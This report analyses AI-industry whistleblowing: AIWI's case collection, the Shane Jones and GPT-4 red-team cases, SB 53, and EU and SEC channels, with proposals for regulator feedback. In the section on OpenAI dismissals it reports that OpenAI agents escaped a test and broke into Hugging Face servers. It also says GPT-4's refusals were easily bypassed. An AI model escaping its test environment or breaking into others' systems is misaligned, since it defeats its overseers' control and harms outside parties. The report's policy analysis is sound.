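In 2026 AIWI was recruiting staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta for another survey, developed with Coventry University. The survey covers barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels people use. To catch impostors, it includes questions that only somebody inside the industry could easily answer. AIWI promised a report but does not appear to have published one. Its list of publications, *Research and News*, included none in July 2026.

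### Twenty-two public cases

AIWI has also collected more than 70 case histories from people at AI and technology companies. By March 2026 it had published 22 of them, six about named people and 16 based on anonymous sources. It classifies the six named cases as follows.

| Person | Company | Concern | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson | Google | A censored search engine for China | Internal, then public and regulatory |
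| Timnit Gebru | Google | Suppression of research on the risks of language models | Internal, then public |
| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | Safety of its self-driving technology | Internal, then regulatory and public |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft | Violent and sexual images from an image generator | Internal, then public and regulatory |
| Frances Haugen | Facebook | Harmful content on social media | Public and regulatory |
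| Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | AI risks and the suppression of warnings | Public and regulatory |

In its newsletter announcing the collection, AIWI said that employees in all six cases raised their concerns internally before taking them outside the company, but its own classification supports this for only four.

Of those four, only Jones clearly met with silence. Gebru got a clear answer when executives blocked her paper, which her manager had approved, and she then lost her job. Krupski faced surveillance and sanctions at Tesla. He won two legal cases but was still unemployed when AIWI published his story. Poulson asked for clarification inside Google for about a month before resigning, so his case might count as one of poor response.

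The anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026, and 13 of the 16 concern OpenAI or xAI. In one, eight people familiar with OpenAI's safety testing told the *Financial Times* that the company had cut the time for testing from months to days. In another, more than 30 current and former xAI workers told *Business Insider* about users' requests for child sexual abuse material. But AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* also includes stories whose sources were Pentagon officials or federal employees. Some stories, such as one about slow progress on OpenAI's Stargate data centres, are closer to ordinary business news than to whistleblowing.

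All 16 reached the public through journalists, but this was almost inevitable because AIWI worked from news articles, company documents, official records and whistleblowers' own websites. Someone who anonymously persuades a manager to delay a dangerous release will rarely appear in any of these. The summaries also don't usually show whether a source had tried an official channel first. One exception is the xAI case about sexual images, where safety teams had "repeatedly warned management".

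A collection like this cannot show how often official channels work. Suppose two companies each receive 200 internal safety concerns in a year. One resolves 190 and the other 100, and one in ten of the unresolved concerns reaches a journalist. That produces one news story about the first company and ten about the second. The internal channel failed in all 11 stories, so a reader would see a 100% failure rate at both companies, even though the first resolved 95% of its concerns. The second company has more stories, but the number of stories also depends on a company's size and how much it interests journalists.

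Calculating the real rate would require knowing how many reports each company received and resolved. None of the six companies that AIWI rates for transparency published this information. OpenAI was the only one of the six to have published its whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic later said it would publish its own, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* When AIWI asked companies to publish their policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which did not name the company.

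Case histories are better for studying why people report. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. It concludes that an AI whistleblower programme would be more effective if it paid rewards, protected whistleblowers and let them report anonymously.

### Shane Jones and the image generator

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, found that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, produced violent and sexualised pictures from harmless requests. Prompts about car accidents, for example, could produce sexualised images of women. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product or at least add safeguards, such as an age restriction. The replies he got are unusually well documented, mainly in AIWI's *Shane Jones*.

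| Recipient | What Jones did | Known reply |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft managers | Reported the problem | Take it to OpenAI, whose DALL-E 3 model the product used |
| OpenAI | Reported it through the channel OpenAI asked for | None at the time |
| OpenAI's board | Published an open letter on LinkedIn | None known from the board; Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he remove it |
| Microsoft's lawyers | Removed the letter and asked why he had to | None, despite repeated requests |
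| Microsoft's "Report It Now" system | Reported the problem | Outside its remit; try OpenAI's website; case closed |
| US senators | Wrote to them | A meeting with Senate committee staff |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Wrote to its chair | Confirmed receipt |
| Microsoft's board | Wrote to it | None known from the board; the company made a public statement |

The exact date Jones used "Report It Now" is unclear. He sent the letters to the FTC and Microsoft's board on 6 March 2024, after three months of trying to get the problem fixed, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2024). The FTC confirmed to journalists that it had his letter but declined to comment further. It has not said publicly whether it investigated.

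Jones's case fits the belief about silence better than any other in AIWI's collection. He published an open letter after OpenAI did not answer him. Microsoft's lawyers did not explain why he had to remove it, and he then went to the Senate and later the FTC. The FTC's handling of his letter cannot have caused his first public disclosure, because he made that disclosure before he approached a regulator.

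Both companies said they had investigated immediately and found no problem with their safeguards. Microsoft also said it had arranged meetings between Jones and its responsible AI staff. If these accounts are right, some of the follow-up happened without Jones learning the result, and final feedback would have corrected his impression that nobody had looked.

But final feedback might not have satisfied him, because he could check whether the problem remained by typing a prompt. A letter saying that the safeguards worked would have contradicted what he saw. He did get a clear answer from "Report It Now", which closed his case, but that didn't settle the matter either.

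After the publicity, some of the prompts Jones had reported stopped working. OpenAI eventually met with him, and later thanked him publicly for finding a different flaw. He kept his job at Microsoft. A colleague would learn from his experience that going public works and won't get them fired, although one case is a poor guide to the odds.

### The GPT-4 tester

Nathan Labenz, the podcast host who interviewed Koch, had a similar experience as an outside tester for OpenAI. In late 2022 he joined the "red team", a group of about two dozen people who looked for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4 before its release. By his account, the testers got no feedback on what they reported. When OpenAI gave them a version that was supposed to refuse harmful requests, they found its refusals trivially easy to get around. He asked whether anyone was worried that safety work was falling behind, but his contacts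 would not say. He thought they had orders to thank the testers and tell them nothing.

Labenz considered going to a journalist but worried that publicity would draw more money into AI and speed up the race. He consulted friends who worked on AI safety, and one of them suggested going to OpenAI's board. He told his contacts at the company his plan, then spoke to a board member, who did not seem to know much about the model. OpenAI removed him from the programme soon afterwards, saying he had talked to people outside the company.

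He now thinks that without those friends he might have gone to the press. He looked for another recipient because OpenAI did not answer him, and his friends' advice helped determine which one he chose. This is only his account, and he has since donated to AIWI and volunteered for it, but it describes more directly than the survey how silence can lead someone to report elsewhere. It also describes reprisal following silence, with OpenAI ignoring his questions and then dismissing him when he asked for help elsewhere.

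### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, risking nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the policy after press coverage.

In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They also wanted an anonymous way to report risks to a company's board, to regulators and to an independent expert body.

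In July, journalists reported that OpenAI insiders had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, to investigate the company's agreements. The insiders alleged that the agreements required staff to get OpenAI's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower awards. Such clauses would obstruct the SEC's official channel for whistleblowers.

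No public response from the SEC is known. The SEC may have contacted the insiders or their lawyers privately, and an investigation may have ended without action or still be open. OpenAI changed its exit agreements after the press coverage but before news of the complaint, so the change is not evidence that the SEC acted. An employee not involved in the complaint would have seen journalists get a result within weeks but no result from the SEC.

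Silence from the SEC could therefore discourage people who never wrote to it. But the complaint was about legal threats. Those who filed it said that OpenAI's contracts kept people from using an official channel, not that one had failed to answer them.

Unlike most recipients of AI safety concerns, the SEC can pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million, though its payments fell steeply to $60 million in fiscal year 2025, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). Koch warned that someone who goes public first may lose the award because the information is no longer new. A safety concern usually has to be framed as a claim about investors to interest the SEC, for example that a company advertised a safety policy and then ignored it.

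### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published its report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

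OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company gave few other details.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working on commitments between companies to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's e-mail, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported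 it within minutes. Balesni's and Wang's accounts appear in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026).

The dismissals are much more relevant to fear of reprisal than to feedback. None of the three is known to have gone elsewhere because a report of wrongdoing went unanswered. The three dispute that they broke the rules, and the public evidence does not settle it. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it has not disclosed. Even so, their colleagues have seen OpenAI dismiss people after contact with outside safety groups, and the three said they feared this had already discouraged open disagreement.

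OpenAI's vagueness probably adds to the fear. Employees who know only that a colleague lost OpenAI's trust, and not which message broke which rule, don't know how to avoid the same mistake. They may decide to tell METR only what a manager has approved. Employers often have privacy reasons for not explaining a dismissal, but those reasons are weaker here because the researchers have published their own accounts. A clear rule about what staff may tell an evaluator would help more than progress updates on their concerns.

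In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out that almost nobody can prove whether this was retaliation, and argue that the uncertainty itself sends a message to everyone still at the company.

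### What the distrust is about

Fear of reprisal is the best-supported explanation. It recurs in the quotations from AIWI's interviews and in the disputes over dismissals, and it explains why so many sources stayed anonymous. Someone who believed only that official channels were useless would have little need to hide from an employer. Anonymity may not be enough to protect sources, however. In February 2026 *The Information* reported that OpenAI's security team had used a special version of ChatGPT, with access to staff messages and e-mail, to look for the sources of leaks. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves in meetings because they feared for their reputations.

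How much people fear speaking up depends on what they say and how many others say it with them. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 amid rising concern about the technology, according to Fortune (2026). Koch estimates that only a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to see the most serious problems. Being one of 1,300 people expressing a general worry is presumably much safer than being the only person who knew about a particular failed test.

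Legal uncertainty makes the fear more reasonable. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether American law would have protected an OpenAI engineer if they had realised before July 2026 that a model could break out of its test environment, and had warned a government body. Protection for private-sector employees mostly covers reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and a dangerous model may not break any law. Newer AI laws fill only part of this gap.

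Employees also doubt that officials would understand them. Koch gives the example of a researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models and would have to explain a result to a state attorney general without being sure it was alarming. One senior member of a company's safety staff told AIWI that being unable to judge a risk's severity was itself an extremely high barrier to speaking up, while junior staff often rated this barrier lower. Prompt replies from a regulator might not persuade these employees that it has the expertise to act.

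Silence after a report has the least direct support as a cause. Jones and Labenz both describe it, and in both cases it led to escalation. Among AIWI's 22 cases, Jones's is the only one whose published account clearly shows unanswered reports leading to public disclosure. There may be others, since journalists rarely print what an anonymous source's manager said. Some insiders believed internal reports were futile, but AIWI did not establish whether unanswered reports had caused that belief.

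## How reports about AI companies could be answered

Employees of AI companies have gained new official channels for reporting since Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published their open letter in 2024, but these channels differ widely in how much feedback employees are promised. California requires the largest AI companies to write to some whistleblowers every month but does not require its Attorney General to reply. The European Union's regulator has promised to reply to whistleblowers.

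### What the law promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must run an internal channel for anonymous reports of catastrophic risks or breaches of the Act. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires the channel to include "a monthly update to the person who made the disclosure" on the status of the investigation and any action the company has taken. Every quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

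This channel has to carry messages in both directions so that the company can send the reporter updates. The duty to send them apparently continues if the reporter leaves the company. The Act sets no end date for the updates and does not separately require the company to acknowledge a report or explain why it closed a case. A company could probably comply by writing each month that its investigation continues and it has taken no action.

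The channel is for any "covered employee", meaning someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring somebody. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a court could read this definition broadly enough to include information security staff, or narrowly enough to exclude part of a safety team. Contractors get no protection, although AI companies often hire them to test models. Other employees keep California's general protection for reporting violations of the law and may be able to use the internal channel, but the Act does not clearly entitle them to monthly updates.

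A company that failed to send an update could be fined at most $10,000 per violation, according to the Institute for Law & AI, because the duty to send updates is in the Labor Code. The Act's penalties of up to $1 million apply to other duties, such as publishing safety information and reporting incidents. In January 2026 the institute listed OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet both the computing and revenue thresholds, though others have probably met them since.

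A covered employee can report directly to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but the Act does not require the Attorney General to reply. From 2027, the Attorney General must send the state legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the reports the office has reviewed. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that the Act does not specify whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. California's is more likely, because the yearly report goes to the state legislature.

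Employees can also call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Staff must by law refer each call to the appropriate authority and keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1102.7*). Staff do not have to call back, so a caller might never learn which agency has the report.

In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, opened an online reporting tool for people with a professional connection to an AI provider. Its secure inbox lets anonymous reporters follow the progress of their report and answer questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the reporter within 14 working days whether it is competent to handle the case (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).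 It gives feedback on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. The earlier answer about competence is especially useful because a reporter who has contacted the wrong office finds out in about three weeks instead of three months.

The office welcomes reports about activities that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust, as well as breaches of the AI Act. Three staff members receive all the reports, and they need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI advised on the tool's policies and likes the design, but says it cannot verify how well the protections work in practice. (The office also has a separate complaints tool, which requires a name and contact details, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*.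 An insider who used it by mistake would lose their anonymity.)

Protection against retaliation came later than the tool. According to Pingen, the Whistleblower Directive covers reports of AI Act breaches from 2 August 2026. Before then, reporters had to rely mainly on confidentiality, unless their report also concerned something the Directive already covered, such as product safety. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool and get feedback, but EU law will not protect them from dismissal.

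In May 2025, U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would ban retaliation against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. According to the unofficial summary in congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, victims could complain to the Labor Department, sue if the department failed to act, and win reinstatement and double back pay. The summary lists no provision that would require anyone to acknowledge a report, send updates or explain a decision.

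In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors, as Sayidali and colleagues describe. By late September Grassley was trying to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. One senator had objected in private, according to a summary of *Politico*'s reporting in The Signals Network's *Whistleblowing in the News*.

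Congress could also end the monthly updates required by California's SB 53, which gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it. A House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft would also override them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Depending on the final wording, even a federal law that was stricter about dangerous models could end the updates.

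### What companies promise

Few companies publish their whistleblowing policies, so outsiders know little about what companies promise beyond these duties. SB 53 does not require developers to publish the rules of their internal channels or the number of updates they send, so a researcher choosing between two employers usually cannot compare how each would answer a safety concern. A useful policy would specify whether contractors and former staff get updates, who writes them, and what the company will explain when it closes a case.

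The law firm Debevoise advises companies to answer whistleblowers promptly, because frustrated whistleblowers may take their complaints outside the company. Companies also have reason to hurry because, under a Justice Department programme, a company that reports its own crime within 120 days of an internal complaint may escape prosecution.

Debevoise also suggests explaining the costs, risks and business effects of the alternatives a reporter would prefer. This might satisfy an employee who had not known about a competing risk. But if a company writes to a safety researcher that a delay would cost too much, the researcher learns that the company knew about the danger and decided to accept it. That letter could become the best evidence in a report to a regulator. A company that fears this will probably write something vaguer, so reporters may learn very little from the monthly updates it is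 required to send.

### Where finance and tax are a poor guide

Only a few people may know about a dangerous test result, while dozens might handle a false sales figure at a large company. Suppose 12 people saw the test result, seven of them worked on the published safety summary, and two of the seven objected to leaving the result out. If the regulator asks for the minutes of the meeting where they objected, managers will suspect those two. An update can be just as revealing if it changes what the reporter does. A tester who reads on Monday that the regulator wants the test logs, and copies them on Tuesday, may leave a record that the company's security team can find.

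The Institute for Law & AI thinks companies will often be able to work out who sent an anonymous internal report, and notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them from trying. Restricting the channel to covered employees makes this easier because fewer people could have sent the report. Letting all staff use the channel would therefore also protect the safety team.

People who report concerns at AI companies can often judge the company's answer themselves. If a company writes that it has "reviewed the evaluation", a safety researcher will want to know whether anyone ran it again, on which version of the model, and with the safety filters on or off. Shane Jones could check Microsoft's assurances about its image generator by typing a prompt. A vague reply therefore probably loses more trust with them than with a bank clerk who cannot see the evidence, although nobody has compared the two.

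A regulator also needs experts to write a convincing answer. The Institute for Law & AI says that California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, both need access to specialised expertise. Feedback from such experts could help reporters decide whether they should be worried at all. Many insiders doubt their own judgement of risks, and AIWI hopes the AI Office will assess concerns for them. An explanation of why a test result seems harmless could be very welcome if it came from somebody who understands the test.

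People who report fraud or tax evasion usually allege that somebody broke a rule, but an AI company can create a serious danger without breaking one. SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk even if the company's conduct is lawful. The risk must be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and it must arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. Grassley's bill would set a much lower bar by protecting warnings about any "substantial and specific" danger to the public. But protecting the person who gives a warning does not give an agency the power to act on it, so regulators may have to close some well-founded reports without acting. If they write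 only "case closed", the reporter could reasonably think they had not believed the report.

The usual deadlines are also long compared with the time between model releases. Suppose a company releases a new model every 60 days and employees send reports at random times in between.

| When the recipient replies | Share of replies that come after the next release |
|---|---|
| Three months | 100% |
| One month | 50% |
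| Seven working days (about nine days) | 15% |
| One day | 2% |

The real shares are probably higher, because companies do much of their testing shortly before a release, when employees are most likely to find something alarming. SB 53's faster deadlines apply to companies reporting incidents to the authorities. A company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of these incidents involve harm that has already happened, and an employee who warns of a future incident still has to wait for a monthly letter.

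Repeating some AI test results in a message would be dangerous if the wrong person read it. For example, a result might describe how a model helped somebody make a pathogen. The regulator can avoid this by referring to "the tests you described", since the reporter knows what they were. If another government agency ran secret tests on the same model, the regulator may not even be able to say that those tests exist. Market-sensitive information is a more ordinary problem, but it is more serious at AI companies because they often pay staff partly in shares.

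### A case of withheld test results

Suppose a tester at a large AI developer finds in March that a new model gives expert-level help with making a dangerous virus. The company releases the model on 1 April. SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by then, but the summary it publishes omits the virus test. On 8 April the tester sends the missing results to a regulator through an anonymous inbox.

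| When | What the regulator could tell the tester | What should wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April | The report has arrived, a named team has it, and the next message will come on 8 May | Whether anyone else has reported the same thing |
| 8 May | How staff understand the concern, whether they have the power to handle it, and any open questions | When they will contact the company, and what other witnesses have said |
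| 8 July | Whether the case is still open, what staff still need from the tester, and when they will next write | What the company's documents show, and whether a penalty is likely |
| Closure | The reasons for closing the case, any action that the regulator can lawfully disclose, and how to challenge the decision | Hazardous details, trade secrets, and colleagues' evidence if a court case may follow |

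The April message should also warn the tester to read messages only on a private device and not to collect more documents without legal advice. The regulator may be unable to warn the tester just before it contacts the company, so the message should explain that the company may learn of an inquiry at any time. A general warning at the start protects the tester without revealing the investigators' plans.

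In May the regulator could restate the concern, as the NRC does, so the tester can correct any misunderstanding. It could also ask an open question, such as "Who normally decides which results go into the summary?"

By July the company may know about the inquiry from a formal demand for documents. The regulator may still have to keep the demand from the tester if the company is listed on a stock exchange, or if the demand would show that somebody else had come forward. In those cases, the regulator should tell the tester only the status of the case and the next date.

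The closing message could give very different reasons. The company may have left out the result and since published a correction, which the tester can check on its website and would find more convincing than any careful wording. The company may instead have had good grounds to believe that the test was faulty. SB 53 exempts false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the regulator might find no breach of that rule even if the model was dangerous. Or the regulator may agree that the result is worrying but think the harm would fall below the Act's threshold. The tester needs to know which reason applies, because only the last leaves an undisputed danger that nobody has dealt with.

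Suppose instead that the tester writes on Monday and the company plans to release the model on Friday. A promise to acknowledge the report within seven working days is useless here. The law may not help yet either, because the company doesn't have to publish its summary until the release. The company may already have broken its own safety framework, for example by ignoring a result it had promised to review, but SB 53's remedy for that is a civil penalty of up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The Act does not give the Attorney General power to delay the release. The Senate draft that Stan describes would let the federal government block unsafe models.

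The regulator should therefore have someone on duty who understands AI and can read an urgent report the same day. By Tuesday that person should tell the tester whether anyone with authority has seen the report and whether the regulator has the power to act before Friday. The tester does not need to know what the regulator will do. If the regulator cannot act in time, it should say so at once and name others to whom the tester can report with legal protection, such as a federal agency or a senior person at the company.

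This honesty is risky because a tester who learns that nobody can stop the release might call a journalist. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. The EU's Directive can protect such disclosure. However, a tester who hears nothing until Friday could also call a journalist, and would know less about the alternatives.

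If urgent reports get faster answers, some people will call everything urgent. The regulator can limit this by asking for the planned release date and the specific harm the reporter expects. Catching one dangerous release would justify wasting a few days of expert time on reports that turn out not to be urgent.

### Which promises are worth making

Setting fixed dates for contacting the whistleblower is a good first step. The dates reveal nothing about the investigators' plans, and someone has to open the file before each one, which might have kept the first Abbott complaint from being overlooked.

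Monthly updates to whistleblowers would take a modest amount of staff time. If each message takes 20 minutes, sending one every month for each of 800 open reports, roughly the FCA's backlog in April 2022, would take about 3,200 hours a year, or two full-time staff.

A more serious objection is that updates could falsely reassure people. Empty progress updates like the FCA's could do more harm if people believed them, because a tester who trusts one may wait quietly while the company releases a dangerous model. Each message could therefore include the date when someone last worked on the case. Few managers would want to send "Nobody has looked at your report since 3 May", and some would assign an investigator to avoid it. Breaking a promise to send updates is worse than not making one, so an agency that cannot keep to monthly dates should promise quarterly ones.

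Telling whistleblowers why a report was closed takes little extra work if investigators have to record the reasons anyway. The FCA's survey and the Florida study of domestic violence suggest that reasons are unlikely to satisfy people who dislike the outcome, but a reason still helps an AI company's employee decide what to do next. An employee told "We have no power over this" could try another agency, while one told "we ran the test again and could not reproduce your result" could check the test. The regulator could choose the reason from a short standard list, which would reduce the chance of accidentally disclosing a company's secrets. It could then add a sentence where the law allows.

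A whistleblower may publish the reason the regulator gives them. If the regulator admitted in a letter that a danger was real but lawful, publication would embarrass the regulator and perhaps the company. But lawmakers need to know about such gaps in the law. The regulator could publish yearly totals for each reason so that lawmakers don't have to learn about the gaps from a leaked letter.

Two-way anonymous messaging has stronger support, at least as a way to improve investigations. It made anonymous whistleblowers more credible in Young's experiment, and it would have given the bank in the ACCA research a way to send its answer. Reporters at AI companies have good reason to stay anonymous and can answer technical questions that few outsiders could, so both they and the people handling their reports would gain from it.

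In a small team, however, follow-up questions can help identify the reporter. "Which draft of the results did you see?" is a sensible question from a regulator, but an employer could use it to reduce 12 suspects to three. The Institute for Law & AI worries about channels run by a company's own lawyers, whose duty is to the company. An outside operator could pass questions along, remove identifying details from the answers, and tell reporters that they may refuse any question. This adds another organisation that could leak, and it costs money, though a company with $500 million in revenue can afford it.

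Many of the British advice line's callers had tried another official recipient, so naming a second recipient in advance would fit what reporters already do. It might also keep some people from going to the press, as friends' advice may have done for Nathan Labenz. A company could promise that if it misses two updates, or if a release is less than a week away, the reporter may go directly to a named director or regulator. SB 53 already requires companies to show reports to their directors, but a quarterly meeting could easily come after the release.

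Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely and may duplicate work. An agency can keep the number of recipients small, as the AI Office did when it decided to send all reports to three people. Two recipients could also each assume that the other was dealing with the problem, so the backup should have to find out what the original recipient has done before replying.

Offering an appeal in every case is harder to justify. The best precedent is the right of federal employees to comment on their agency's report through OSC. The main benefit of an appeal is catching errors, which AI experts are well placed to do. A tester might notice that the regulator had examined the public version of the model, with its filters on, when the dangerous result came from an earlier version without them. However, there is no evidence that a right of appeal makes people more likely to report again, and some people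 will appeal only because they dislike the decision.

A regulator could keep the cost of appeals down by allowing only one, within a few weeks, for reporters who can point to a factual mistake or to evidence the regulator missed. Someone who did not handle the original case should decide the appeal. If secrecy prevents that person from explaining the decision, they could still read the file and tell the reporter whether staff had examined the concern properly, as the Complaints Commissioner does for the FCA.
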